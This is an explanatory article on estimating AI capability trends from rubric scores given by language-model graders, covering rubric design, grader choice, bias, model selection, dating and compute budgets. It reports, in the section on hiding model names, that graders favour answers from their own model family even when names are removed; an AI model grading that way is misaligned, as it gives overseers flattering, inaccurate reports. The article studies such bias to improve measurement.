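# Measuring AI capability trends with a fixed rubric and a language-model grader: what the fitted rate shows and how grader bias changes it

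## What is measured, and how one trend is produced

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and carry out written tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers release new models every few months, and researchers track the improvement by giving older and newer models the same tasks and comparing the results. Some tasks can be scored mechanically, because a multiple-choice question has a correct option and software either passes its tests or fails them. A legal memo, a critique of an argument or a research report has no answer key, so someone has to read it and judge how good it is.

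Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used one language model to grade the answers of others. The grader scores every answer against the same written rubric. Researchers then average the scores for each model, plot the averages against release dates, and fit a line through the points. The slope of that line is an estimate of how fast the capability is rising.

### Why a grader, and why a rate

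*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) illustrates what judging open-ended work involves. It contains 951 critiques of short position texts, on subjects from decision theory to politics. Experts rated each critique on how central its target was to the position, how well its attack succeeded, how much of it was true, how clear it was and how much of it was "dead weight". A program cannot look up any of these qualities. The older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but two good stories may share very few words. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that such metrics do poorly on tasks like story generation.

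Experts can grade models' work, but this is slow and expensive. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people from the relevant occupations to compare models' work with a human professional's on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons per task for each model, grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, about a full-time working year. A grading model does the same reading far faster and more cheaply.

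A buyer can choose the best available model from a ranking, but a forecaster needs a rate of improvement to estimate how much better the next model will be, and when. Published work now often reports one. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's leading models improved "roughly linearly over time" on their tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best score so far rose from 19.1 for a model released in August 2025 to 82.2 for one released in October 2026. The paper cautions that only current models were tested, so the line shows when those models came out, not the history of the field. Thirteen of the 18 models date from September or October 2026, which leaves very little spread in time for estimating a rate.

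### One run from start to finish

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the whole procedure to AI agents, which are models that work through a job step by step with software tools. Its figures show what each stage produces.

A run begins with the choice of tasks, which then stay the same for every model. If the tasks changed, scores could rise because the tasks were easier, even if the models were no better. Li and colleagues built 842 tasks, about 31% of them in technology and 25% in business, with the rest spread over creative work, general knowledge and building agents.

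The answers come from a *panel*, a set of models released at different dates that all do the same tasks. Li and colleagues used eight models and ran them all in the same software framework, so that differences in tools would not be mistaken for differences between models. They left out OpenAI's GPT models because GPT-5.5 had helped write the tasks, which might have made the tasks easier for related models.

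Before grading, the researchers should hide which model wrote which answer. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false model names shifted preference scores by as much as 50 percentage points. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that graders raised scores for material labeled "self" and lowered them for material labeled "other", regardless of who had produced it. The researchers should also remove clues to the model's identity from file names, which had a small but persistent effect in the experiments in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026).

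Hiding model names from graders is necessary but has limited effect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from their files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, a study of graders ranking medical answers, found that graders favored their own model's answers by 1.24 rank positions when names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this preference by less than a tenth of a position. Most of the preference therefore comes from something in the text, so hiding names does not remove it.

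The *rubric* is the written scoring standard, identical for every model, and the *grader* is the language model that applies it (much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge" or "autograder"). The grader receives the task, the rubric and one answer, and returns a *score*. Gu and colleagues list the common formats: whole numbers from 1 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a continuous scale from 0 to 100, or a plain yes or no. Li and colleagues' rubrics split each task into separate requirements, and GPT-5.5 judged each one yes or no. In the looser of their two scoring schemes, the score is the share of requirements that the agent met.

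Averaging over tasks gives one number per model. When written guidance is available to the agent, the eight models' averages on requirements for the finished work range from 70.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 85.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The last step is to plot those averages against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope is the *fitted rate*, in rubric points or percentage points per unit of time. Li and colleagues obtained 1.32 percentage points a month (about 16 a year) with a rubric for the finished work. Using the same models, tasks and grader, they obtained 2.17 a month (26 a year) with a rubric for how the agent went about the job. The fitted rate therefore depends on the rubric, and a claim such as "agents improve by 16 points a year" means little unless it names the rubric.

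A *calibration set* is a set of answers that both people and the grader have scored, so that researchers can compare the scores and correct the trend if necessary. Li and colleagues compared the grader with a human on 941 yes-or-no decisions across 50 tasks. The two agreed closely, differing on 3.6% of the decisions in one run and 3.4% in another. But all 941 decisions concern the work of one model, Opus 4.8, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the grader scores older and weaker models the same way. This gap may be small for ranking today's models, but it matters a good deal for the slope of a trend that includes older ones.

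### One answer at a time, or two

In the run above, the grader scores each answer by itself, which is called pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the grader instead compares two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like models sound in 47 languages, found that graders did better when they saw two answers together than when they saw one, with gains of up to 18.0% in predicting which answer people preferred. A second answer gives the grader something to compare the first with. But forcing a grader to choose can produce a winner even when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders' average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same graders still picked winners when they saw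 the answers in pairs, and on many questions the winner changed from one repetition to the next.

Single scores are more practical than pairwise comparisons for measuring a trend, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Five models make 10 pairs for each task, and twenty make 190. The meaning of a single score also does not depend on which other model was in the comparison. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pointwise scoring as particularly important for applications that need calibrated absolute judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues combined the two approaches by comparing every model with the same fixed human answer and tracking the percentage of comparisons that each model won. This method still gives the grader a second answer to help with the judgment, and it yields one number per model to plot.

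### A trend small enough to work by hand

In a hypothetical example, five models are released six months apart. People rate their answers on a ten-point scale, and the mean ratings, from the oldest model to the newest, are 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0.

The usual way to fit the line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With t for release date and y for rating, the slope is

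slope = Σ (t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ (t − mean t)²

The mean date is 1 year and the mean rating is 5.0, and the rest is a short table.

| Release date (years) | Mean human rating | Date minus mean | Rating minus mean | Product | Date difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
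| 2 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum | | | | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The slope is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1.0 rating point a year. The line starts at 4.0 and goes through all five points exactly, which real data rarely do.

If the same five models had instead been rated 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4, their ranking would be identical, but the slope would be 0.2 points per year. The first line, if extended, reaches a rating of 8 in year 4, while this one reaches it in year 20, though extending a straight line that far may not be justified. Two people could therefore agree on the ranking of the models and still make forecasts sixteen years apart.

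### From MT-Bench to the present

Grading with language models took its current shape in 2023. Others had already tried it, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning and coding, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, graded the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time on the opening questions, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

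Those percentages come from pairwise grading. Zheng and colleagues also tried single scores from 1 to 10 and found about the same agreement with people on cases without ties. They used single scores for their table of models because the method was simpler and scaled better, but warned that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

According to *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design benchmarks, the share of benchmarks that use language models for scoring rose by about 8 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. From the first eight months of 2024 to the same months of 2026, the share rose in 12 of 13 subject areas. The exception was engineering, where it fell from 32.8% to 30.5%.

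Later tests support the warning. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that moving to a newer version within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest shift is more than one point, or over a year of progress in the five-model example. Researchers also can't assume that a newer grader is more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions in two model families and found a reliable gain in only two, both at the step up from the smallest model tested. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent improvement across releases when models judged whether search results were relevant.

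### What belongs to the models and what to the grader

A score depends on both the answer and the grader, so a trend line fitted to scores does too. The question for any graded trend is therefore which of its features come from the models and which come from the grader.

The problem predates automated grading and also affects human judges. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose between the replies. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved so much that a typical late one would be expected to score about 78% against a typical early one. Yet the overall share of votes for "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Within pairs of models that had not changed, that share rose steadily, so the cause must be the voters or the questions they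 asked. A plot of the overall share would therefore have shown almost no progress.

An automated grader with fixed weights can misjudge some models more than others, even though it does not become stricter over time. Suppose that, in the five-model example, a grader matches the human mean scores for the four older models but scores the newest half a point too high. The numerator of the slope increases by 0.5 × 1.0, so the slope rises from 1.0 to 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2. The grader's error alone raises the measured rate of progress by 20%.

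Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score work from three of their models on the 50 tasks, and compared its scores with those of GPT-5.5. Both graders ranked the three models in the same order on all six measures tried, but the gaps between the models differed. On the finished work, with guidance and the looser scoring, Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.6 Flash by 7.8 points when GPT-5.5 graded and by 11.8 when Sonnet 5.5 did. Either set of scores is enough to find which model is ahead, but a slope depends on the size of the gaps, and we can't tell from the two graders' scores alone which gap is right.

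## Writing the rubric and running the grader

The two graders in SkillForgeBench applied the same rubrics to the same work but disagreed about the size of the gaps between models. Researchers can't remove all such disagreement, but the amount depends partly on how they word the rubric and set up the grading run, and they control both before collecting any scores.

### Four kinds of rubric

The simplest rubric has one overall scale. For PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, the scale runs from 1 to 6, with a description of each score. The grader reads an essay and returns one number. Researchers convert the scores to percentages to compare them with other tasks, so a 4 becomes 60% because it is three of the five steps from 1 to 6. The grader has to weigh an essay's strengths against its weaknesses, and the single number doesn't show how it did so.

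A rubric with several scored dimensions makes the weights explicit. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software for such rubrics and a test set called CHARM-100. It contains 100 chatbot conversations, each scored for factual accuracy, satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity and length. The grader judges each dimension in a separate call. The software converts each verdict into a value v between 0 and 1 and combines the values using weights w:

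score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose factual accuracy has a weight of 2, and helpfulness and naturalness each have a weight of 1. An answer that is accurate (1), fairly helpful (0.75) and rather stilted (0.5) scores (2 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.81.

The weights affect the trend as well as the scores, because the slope of a weighted average is the weighted average of the slopes. If helpfulness rises by 0.10 a year and naturalness by 0.02, equal weights give a fitted rate of 0.06 a year, while giving helpfulness three times the weight of naturalness gives 0.08.

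The SkillForgeBench rubrics were checklists of yes-or-no criteria. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) also uses checklists for APEX, a benchmark of 400 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. In one published example, the model gets a spreadsheet and has to work out what investors would earn by buying a distributor of heating and cooling supplies and selling it in either of two years. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, so a response that meets seven scores 70%. One criterion requires an annual return of 29.79% for the earlier sale and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. Several criteria depend on the same calculation, so one early mistake can make a response fail more than one of them.

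The remaining design gives the grader a reference answer. For *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had a strong model extract the official answers and marking criteria from Taiwanese national exams. One six-point civics question has a single criterion with seven levels. The grader compares the tested model's answer with the official one and picks a level. An answer that earns five points scores 5/6, or 0.83.

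### Simple and complicated grading methods

At the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of running a grader:

- With a single rubric, the grader receives the whole scoring scale and returns a score in one call.
- With a list of items, the grader checks one required element per call, yes or no, and software adds up the results.
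- In criteria decomposition, a language model breaks a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer sets their weights.
- In metaprompting, a language model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading starts.
- In prompt optimization, a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest grading error.

To save scarce human ratings, Dev and colleagues tuned the decomposition weights and the DSPy prompts on answers that a language model had written.

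They tested the methods on 235 PERSUADE essays, 596 replies to requests for harmful content, 48 biology answers and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. People had already scored all of these. Five models served as graders: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives the average distance between the grader's and human scores across the five graders, as a percentage of the scale.

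| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | not run | not run | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | not run | not run |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| DSPy | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric has the smallest error on three of the four tasks. On essays its lead over metaprompting is negligible, but on harmful requests it has less than half the error of criteria decomposition. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is measured against weak baseline graders, not the other four methods. The baselines were Prometheus, an open model trained for grading but built on an older and weaker base model, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

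Some of the complicated methods probably led graders to give nearly every answer the same score. With the DSPy prompt, four of the five graders had exactly the same error on the DNA logs, 18.8%. With the metaprompted rubric, four had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on harmful requests. Different models rarely make errors of such similar size. If a grader gives every answer the same score, the fitted rate is zero, even if the models being graded have improved. Dev and colleagues think that DSPy overfitted, meaning that its prompts suited the machine-written practice answers and not the real ones.

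The study's graders are old, and it included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Its advice to start simple may still hold for newer graders, but the gaps it measured are probably a different size for them.

### How much the answer key does

Lin used newer models to test how capable a grader needs to be when the rubric is good. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended exam questions. Each of these six configurations then graded every answer three times. They also graded a blank sheet and, where the exam board had published one, the official answer, for a total of 3,456 grades.

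Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. When Luna answered with more reasoning effort, its scores rose by as much as 0.143 of full marks. More effort in grading changed the average score by less than 0.01. Six configurations of two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper graders.

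Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six graders score the same answers again. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It is 1 when graders are interchangeable. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and about the same, 0.888, with the official answer but no criteria or levels. When he removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

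Without the official answer, the grader also gave scores that were closer together. This matters more for a trend than the general rise in scores, because it usually makes a line fitted to the scores too flat. The typical spread between the six writers fell to 68% of its former size, and to between 30% and 36% on questions that a grader could check only against the official answer. A mathematics question and one of the civics questions kept their full spread because the grader could work out the answers itself.

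These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. No person marked the answers, so the experiment shows that the graders agreed with each other and placed blank and official answers correctly, but not that an examiner would have agreed with them. It also provides little evidence about tasks with no official answer. The six essays all scored within 0.04 of one another, whether the grader had a rubric with 26 levels or nothing at all. Lin can't tell whether the essays were that similar or the graders were unable to distinguish them. Researchers most need a grader for critiques of arguments and research reports, which are more like the essays than the civics question.

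*Autorubric* suggests that graders do differ when the criteria call for more judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research agents on 65 questions, using 931 yes-or-no criteria written by AI researchers. OpenAI's agent scored 0.620 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded and 0.771 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Grok's scored 0.579 and 0.618. Both graders ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, but the gap between OpenAI's and Grok's was almost four times as large with Gemini (0.153) as with Claude (0.041). The graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

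### Why APEX can use checklists

RAND found that breaking a rubric into criteria made grading worse, yet APEX grades entirely by criteria. The two used very different kinds of criteria, so RAND's finding conflicts less with APEX's method than it seems to.

In RAND's criteria decomposition, a language model divided a general rubric for all essays or all harmful requests into parts. The parts were no more specific to any one answer than the original rubric, and each gave the grader another chance to be wrong. In APEX, experts write new criteria for every task and include the expected results. If the expected return is 29.79%, the grader only has to find the figure in the answer and compare it, without working out whether 29.79% is right. Lin's ablations suggest that such a checklist helps because it supplies the expected answers, rather than because it splits them into separate criteria.

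RAND's list of items is a much closer match to APEX. It beat the single rubric on average on the biology answers, for which experts had written 1 to 22 criteria per question. It helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two smaller GPT models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with everything in one prompt. It did worse than the single rubric on the DNA logs. Dev and colleagues didn't test the list of items and criteria decomposition on the same task, so their results don't show which is better.

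Bencheck and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a short factual statement is easier to judge than overall quality, but graders still make mistakes on expert checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on chemistry answers that people had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples.

A checklist suits tasks where experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain. A model gets no credit for an excellent argument that nobody expected unless the checklist leaves room for it. This problem could grow over the course of a trend study, since later models are more likely to write answers that the experts did not foresee.

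### The scale and the prompt

After choosing a design, researchers have to choose a scoring scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on three scales, with fractional scores allowed. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of sentences to judging open-ended answers. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

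These gaps are small, and the best scale was 0 to 10 for open-ended answers from MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. The kind of task made a much larger difference. On the 0 to 5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.517 for MT-Bench.

The MT-Bench result also shows a weakness in measuring graders by their average error, as RAND did. When people give most answers similar scores, a grader can stay close to those scores without telling better answers from worse ones. The models' average distance from the human score was 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on sentence similarity, so average error alone makes MT-Bench look like the easier task. Researchers who want to estimate a slope should also check how well the grader separates better answers from worse ones.

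*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate over 500 sentences for sentiment and over 500 for toxicity, using three levels of prompt detail and four scales. The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did slightly better than 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, with an average error of 0.44 points compared with 0.55 after conversion to a seven-point scale. This doesn't contradict Li, Zhao and colleagues, because the study did not include a 0 to 5 scale. The −3 to 3 scale caused the most trouble. Graders using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as neutral.

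The same ten models also judged whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, given the right answers. They were 96.5% accurate on average, but this figure is partly circular because the "truth" for 553 of the 600 items was the verdict on which at least 90% of the grader setups agreed. The direction of the errors is more informative. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Changing the model shifted this share even more, by up to 56.1 percentage points, while lower reasoning effort made no difference.

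Two graders can be equally accurate and still produce different trends. A grader that mostly errs by accepting wrong answers raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, because weak models give more wrong answers. This makes progress look slower than it was.

For measuring a trend, using the same scale throughout probably matters more than whether it runs from 0 to 5 or 0 to 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each grader model's scores on three scales to a common range and found that, for MT-Bench, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the same model's scores on different scales averaged about 0.74. Converting a 0 to 10 series to a 0 to 5 scale by halving the scores would therefore introduce errors.

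### One grader, several graders and repeated calls

There is mixed evidence that a grader improves when researchers average scores from several calls to one model or from a panel of different models.

In Lin's experiment, a grader that scored the same answer again gave an identical score 73% of the time, and averaging three passes changed none of the main results. In Rao and Callison-Burch's CHARM-100 tests, using three or five calls raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each setup only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

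Having a model answer a task again is probably a better use of money than grading the same answer again, because a new answer seems to add more information. Bencheck and colleagues had each model answer every APEX task eight times, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In Lin's experiment, repeated gradings of one answer had a standard deviation of about 5% of full marks. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

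Panels had more varied results. Lin found an average ICC of 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six, although a second grader did protect against an unlucky choice of the first. On CHARM-100, Gemini alone was right 60.4% of the time, and voting with two weaker model families lowered that to 57.1%. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Some of their models tended to rate too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled. APEX replaced its original panel with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which made grading faster and easier to follow.

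The arithmetic of averaging explains what a panel can and can't do. Suppose that the score from grader j is

scoreⱼ = quality + shared error + own errorⱼ

Averaging the scores of k graders reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. If the individual errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √k. For example, if five graders all score long answers half a point too high, and each also has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, averaging reduces that standard deviation to about 0.22 but leaves the half-point bias unchanged. If newer models write longer answers, this bias raises the fitted rate, and the graders' close agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

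Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the shared error from quality. They treat the scores as the result of several hidden factors, which are the true quality of the answer and *confounders*, features such as length or style that sway many graders at once. Their method splits the pattern of agreement between graders over many answers into direct links between particular graders and a few broad factors that affect most of them. It then picks one broad factor as quality and weights the graders by how strongly their scores reflect it.

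The researchers tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small models as graders. On all six datasets with numerical scores, it came closer to the human ratings than the other methods they tried, with an average error 17% lower than that of a simple mean. On a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the review, so CARE seems to find the sort of feature it looks for. It reduces the errors such features cause but doesn't remove them. When the researchers added emojis and formatting to answers without changing the content, the panel's simple average moved by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and CARE's score moved by 0.38.

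It is hard to decide which factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the strongest factor, on the assumption that quality accounts for more of the agreement between graders' scores than anything else does. If a shared bias toward length accounts for more, CARE will pick length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption is doubtful, as it may well be in a trend study. For numerical scores, their proof that the method can separate the factors also assumes that quality and the confounders are independent. If newer models in a panel write answers that are both better and longer, that assumption fails, and the graders' scores alone may not be enough to separate quality from length.

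### Rules for a trend study

A trend study needs stricter rules than a ranking of current models, because any change in procedure that coincides with release dates affects the fitted slope.

Researchers should use one version of one grader for the whole panel and record its exact version name, since a developer may update the model behind a general name. Replacing a grader partway through a series needs a separate procedure. Researchers should also fix the prompt, the scale, the reasoning setting and any marked examples before looking at the results. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, a more detailed prompt made nine of the ten graders stricter.

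Researchers should grade all the models' answers in one batch, in random order. Suppose a grader becomes 0.2 points more lenient between March and September without anyone noticing. If researchers grade the two oldest models in the earlier five-model example in March and the other three in September, the slope rises from 1.0 to 1.12 points a year, although the answers are the same. In a single shuffled batch, a change partway through affects old and new models about equally. Researchers should also grade each answer in a separate call, so that the grader does not compare it with the previous one.

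Researchers should hide release dates from the grader, along with model names and revealing file names.

Every batch should include some answers with known scores. In Lin's experiment, the blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. This check takes little effort and quickly exposes a broken prompt. It can't detect errors in the middle of the scale, where most real answers lie, so human ratings are still needed.

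Finally, researchers should store the tasks, the full answers, the rubric, the prompt, the settings and the grader's replies, including its reasons. Lin published every grading report, so anyone can recalculate the paper's figures from them. The answers matter most, because researchers can regrade them in the same batch as a new model's answers but can't get more answers from a model that its developer has withdrawn.

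## Fitting the trend: models, dates, units and curve

Even with a perfect grader, researchers would still have to choose which models to include, what date to assign each one, which unit to use and what curve to fit. Each choice can change the fitted rate, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

### Record-setters, typical models and cheap models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch fits its trend lines only to models that set a record when they came out. The trend rose 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier record-setters, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

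Epoch's table also lists models that set no record, and including them can change the rate a great deal. From the first half of 2023 (23 models) to the first half of 2024 (31 models), the average score rose 16.9 points, from 98.9 to 115.8, while the best score rose only 3.8, from 126.2 to 130.0. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and held the record for almost a year while other models caught up. At other times the two measures agree. From July and August 2025 to the same months of 2026, the average rose 12.0 points and the best score rose 11.6.

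The record score is a better guide than the average to what the best model will be able to do. The average describes typical releases, but it also depends on which models researchers tested, and Epoch's 2023 group includes many small open models with low scores. However, the highest of many slightly noisy scores is usually inflated by luck, and this inflation tends to grow with the number of models. If researchers test more models each year, the record will creep up even without real progress.

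Developers also sell models of different sizes and prices at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, with index scores of 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna together, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. The rate between those two dates depends on which models the researcher picks.

| Older model | Newer model | Points gained | Points a year |
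|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The first two rows each stay within one tier, either the best models or the lowest-scoring ones. The last two mix the tiers and give rates that differ by a factor of three. This can easily happen by accident when a panel consists of whatever models a team could get access to. Researchers can avoid it by following one tier throughout or by fitting a separate line for each.

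The teamwork benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* has a similar problem at its starting point. The first score on its record line, 19.1, belongs to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Two days after that model, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 9.3 points higher on Epoch's index, or about eight months of progress at the record-setters' rate. The teamwork panel does not include GPT-5, so the benchmark's record line probably starts well below the best model of the time and rises too steeply. The paper's caution that only current models took part applies here.

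Older models also become unavailable. The teamwork researchers had tested Qwen 3.7 Max in an earlier round but left it off the leaderboard because its provider now serves it only with third-party data sharing, which has nothing to do with its ability. But developers often shut down old hosted models, while anyone can keep running open models of the same age. If the surviving open models were weaker than the hosted ones, the old end of the trend will be too low and the rate too high. Epoch can fill such gaps with benchmark results that developers published at the time, but researchers with a new rubric need saved answers from the missing models.

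### Release dates and the pull of the end points

Many models have several release dates, because a developer may show a model to selected customers, open it to the public later and update it after that. The teamwork researchers date each model by the first day on which developers could call the tested version through a public interface. Epoch's table gives the date 25 January 2024 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it labels November 2023.

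Such differences matter most for the oldest and newest models in the panel. In the earlier five-model example, moving the newest model's date ten weeks later would lower the slope from 1.0 to about 0.92 points a year.

Errors in the scores have more effect at the ends as well. When one model's score changes by one point, the least-squares slope changes by

(t − mean t) / Σ (t − mean t)²

For the newest of the five models, this is 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4 points a year. For the middle model it is zero, so an error of any size in that model's score would not change the slope.

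When most of a panel's models fall at one end of the date range, the fitted rate can depend on a single model at the other end. Suppose one model dates from year 0 and seventeen date from year 1. The slope is then the average score of the seventeen newer models minus the score of the old one. An error of 5 points in the old model's score changes the rate by 5 points a year, while the same error in one newer model's score changes it by 0.3 points a year. The teamwork panel, with its cluster of recent models, is not quite this lopsided, but the 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b extends 5 points either side of its score.

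Researchers can check for this by leaving out one model at a time and fitting the line again. The slope changes little for Epoch's 13 reasoning record-setters. It is 14.2 points a year with all of them, 14.6 without o1 and 13.8 without GPT-5.5 Pro, and every other omission gives a result between 13.8 and 14.6. Leaving out the first or last model makes less difference because both lie close to the line. The 13 models are spread fairly evenly over 21 months, unlike those in a panel of recent releases.

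### How much computing each model may use

Many current models give better answers when they can reason for longer, try again or use tools over many steps. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular *inference budget*, the amount of computing it may use to answer. The budget is usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic's Opus line and OpenAI's GPT-5 line. Each attempt had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the typical defaults. The models could submit an answer repeatedly, and software summarized their earlier work when it grew too long. The team also used results from two cybersecurity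 tests it had run in much the same way on an overlapping set of models.

Larger budgets helped substantially on the cybersecurity tests, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A fixed small budget can therefore hide a growing share of what new models can do.

Suppose an older model scores 40% with both a small and a large computing budget, while a newer model scores 45% with the small budget and 60% with the large one. The measured gain is 5 points at the small budget and 20 at the large one, and both figures are correct. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, and publishing the whole curve of score against computing.

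It is less clear how much this matters for essays, memos and critiques. Of the seven benchmarks, only HealthBench, which asks models medical questions, uses written rubrics with partial credit. The team doesn't report substantial gains from more tokens on HealthBench, but letting models resubmit did improve scores on all seven benchmarks.

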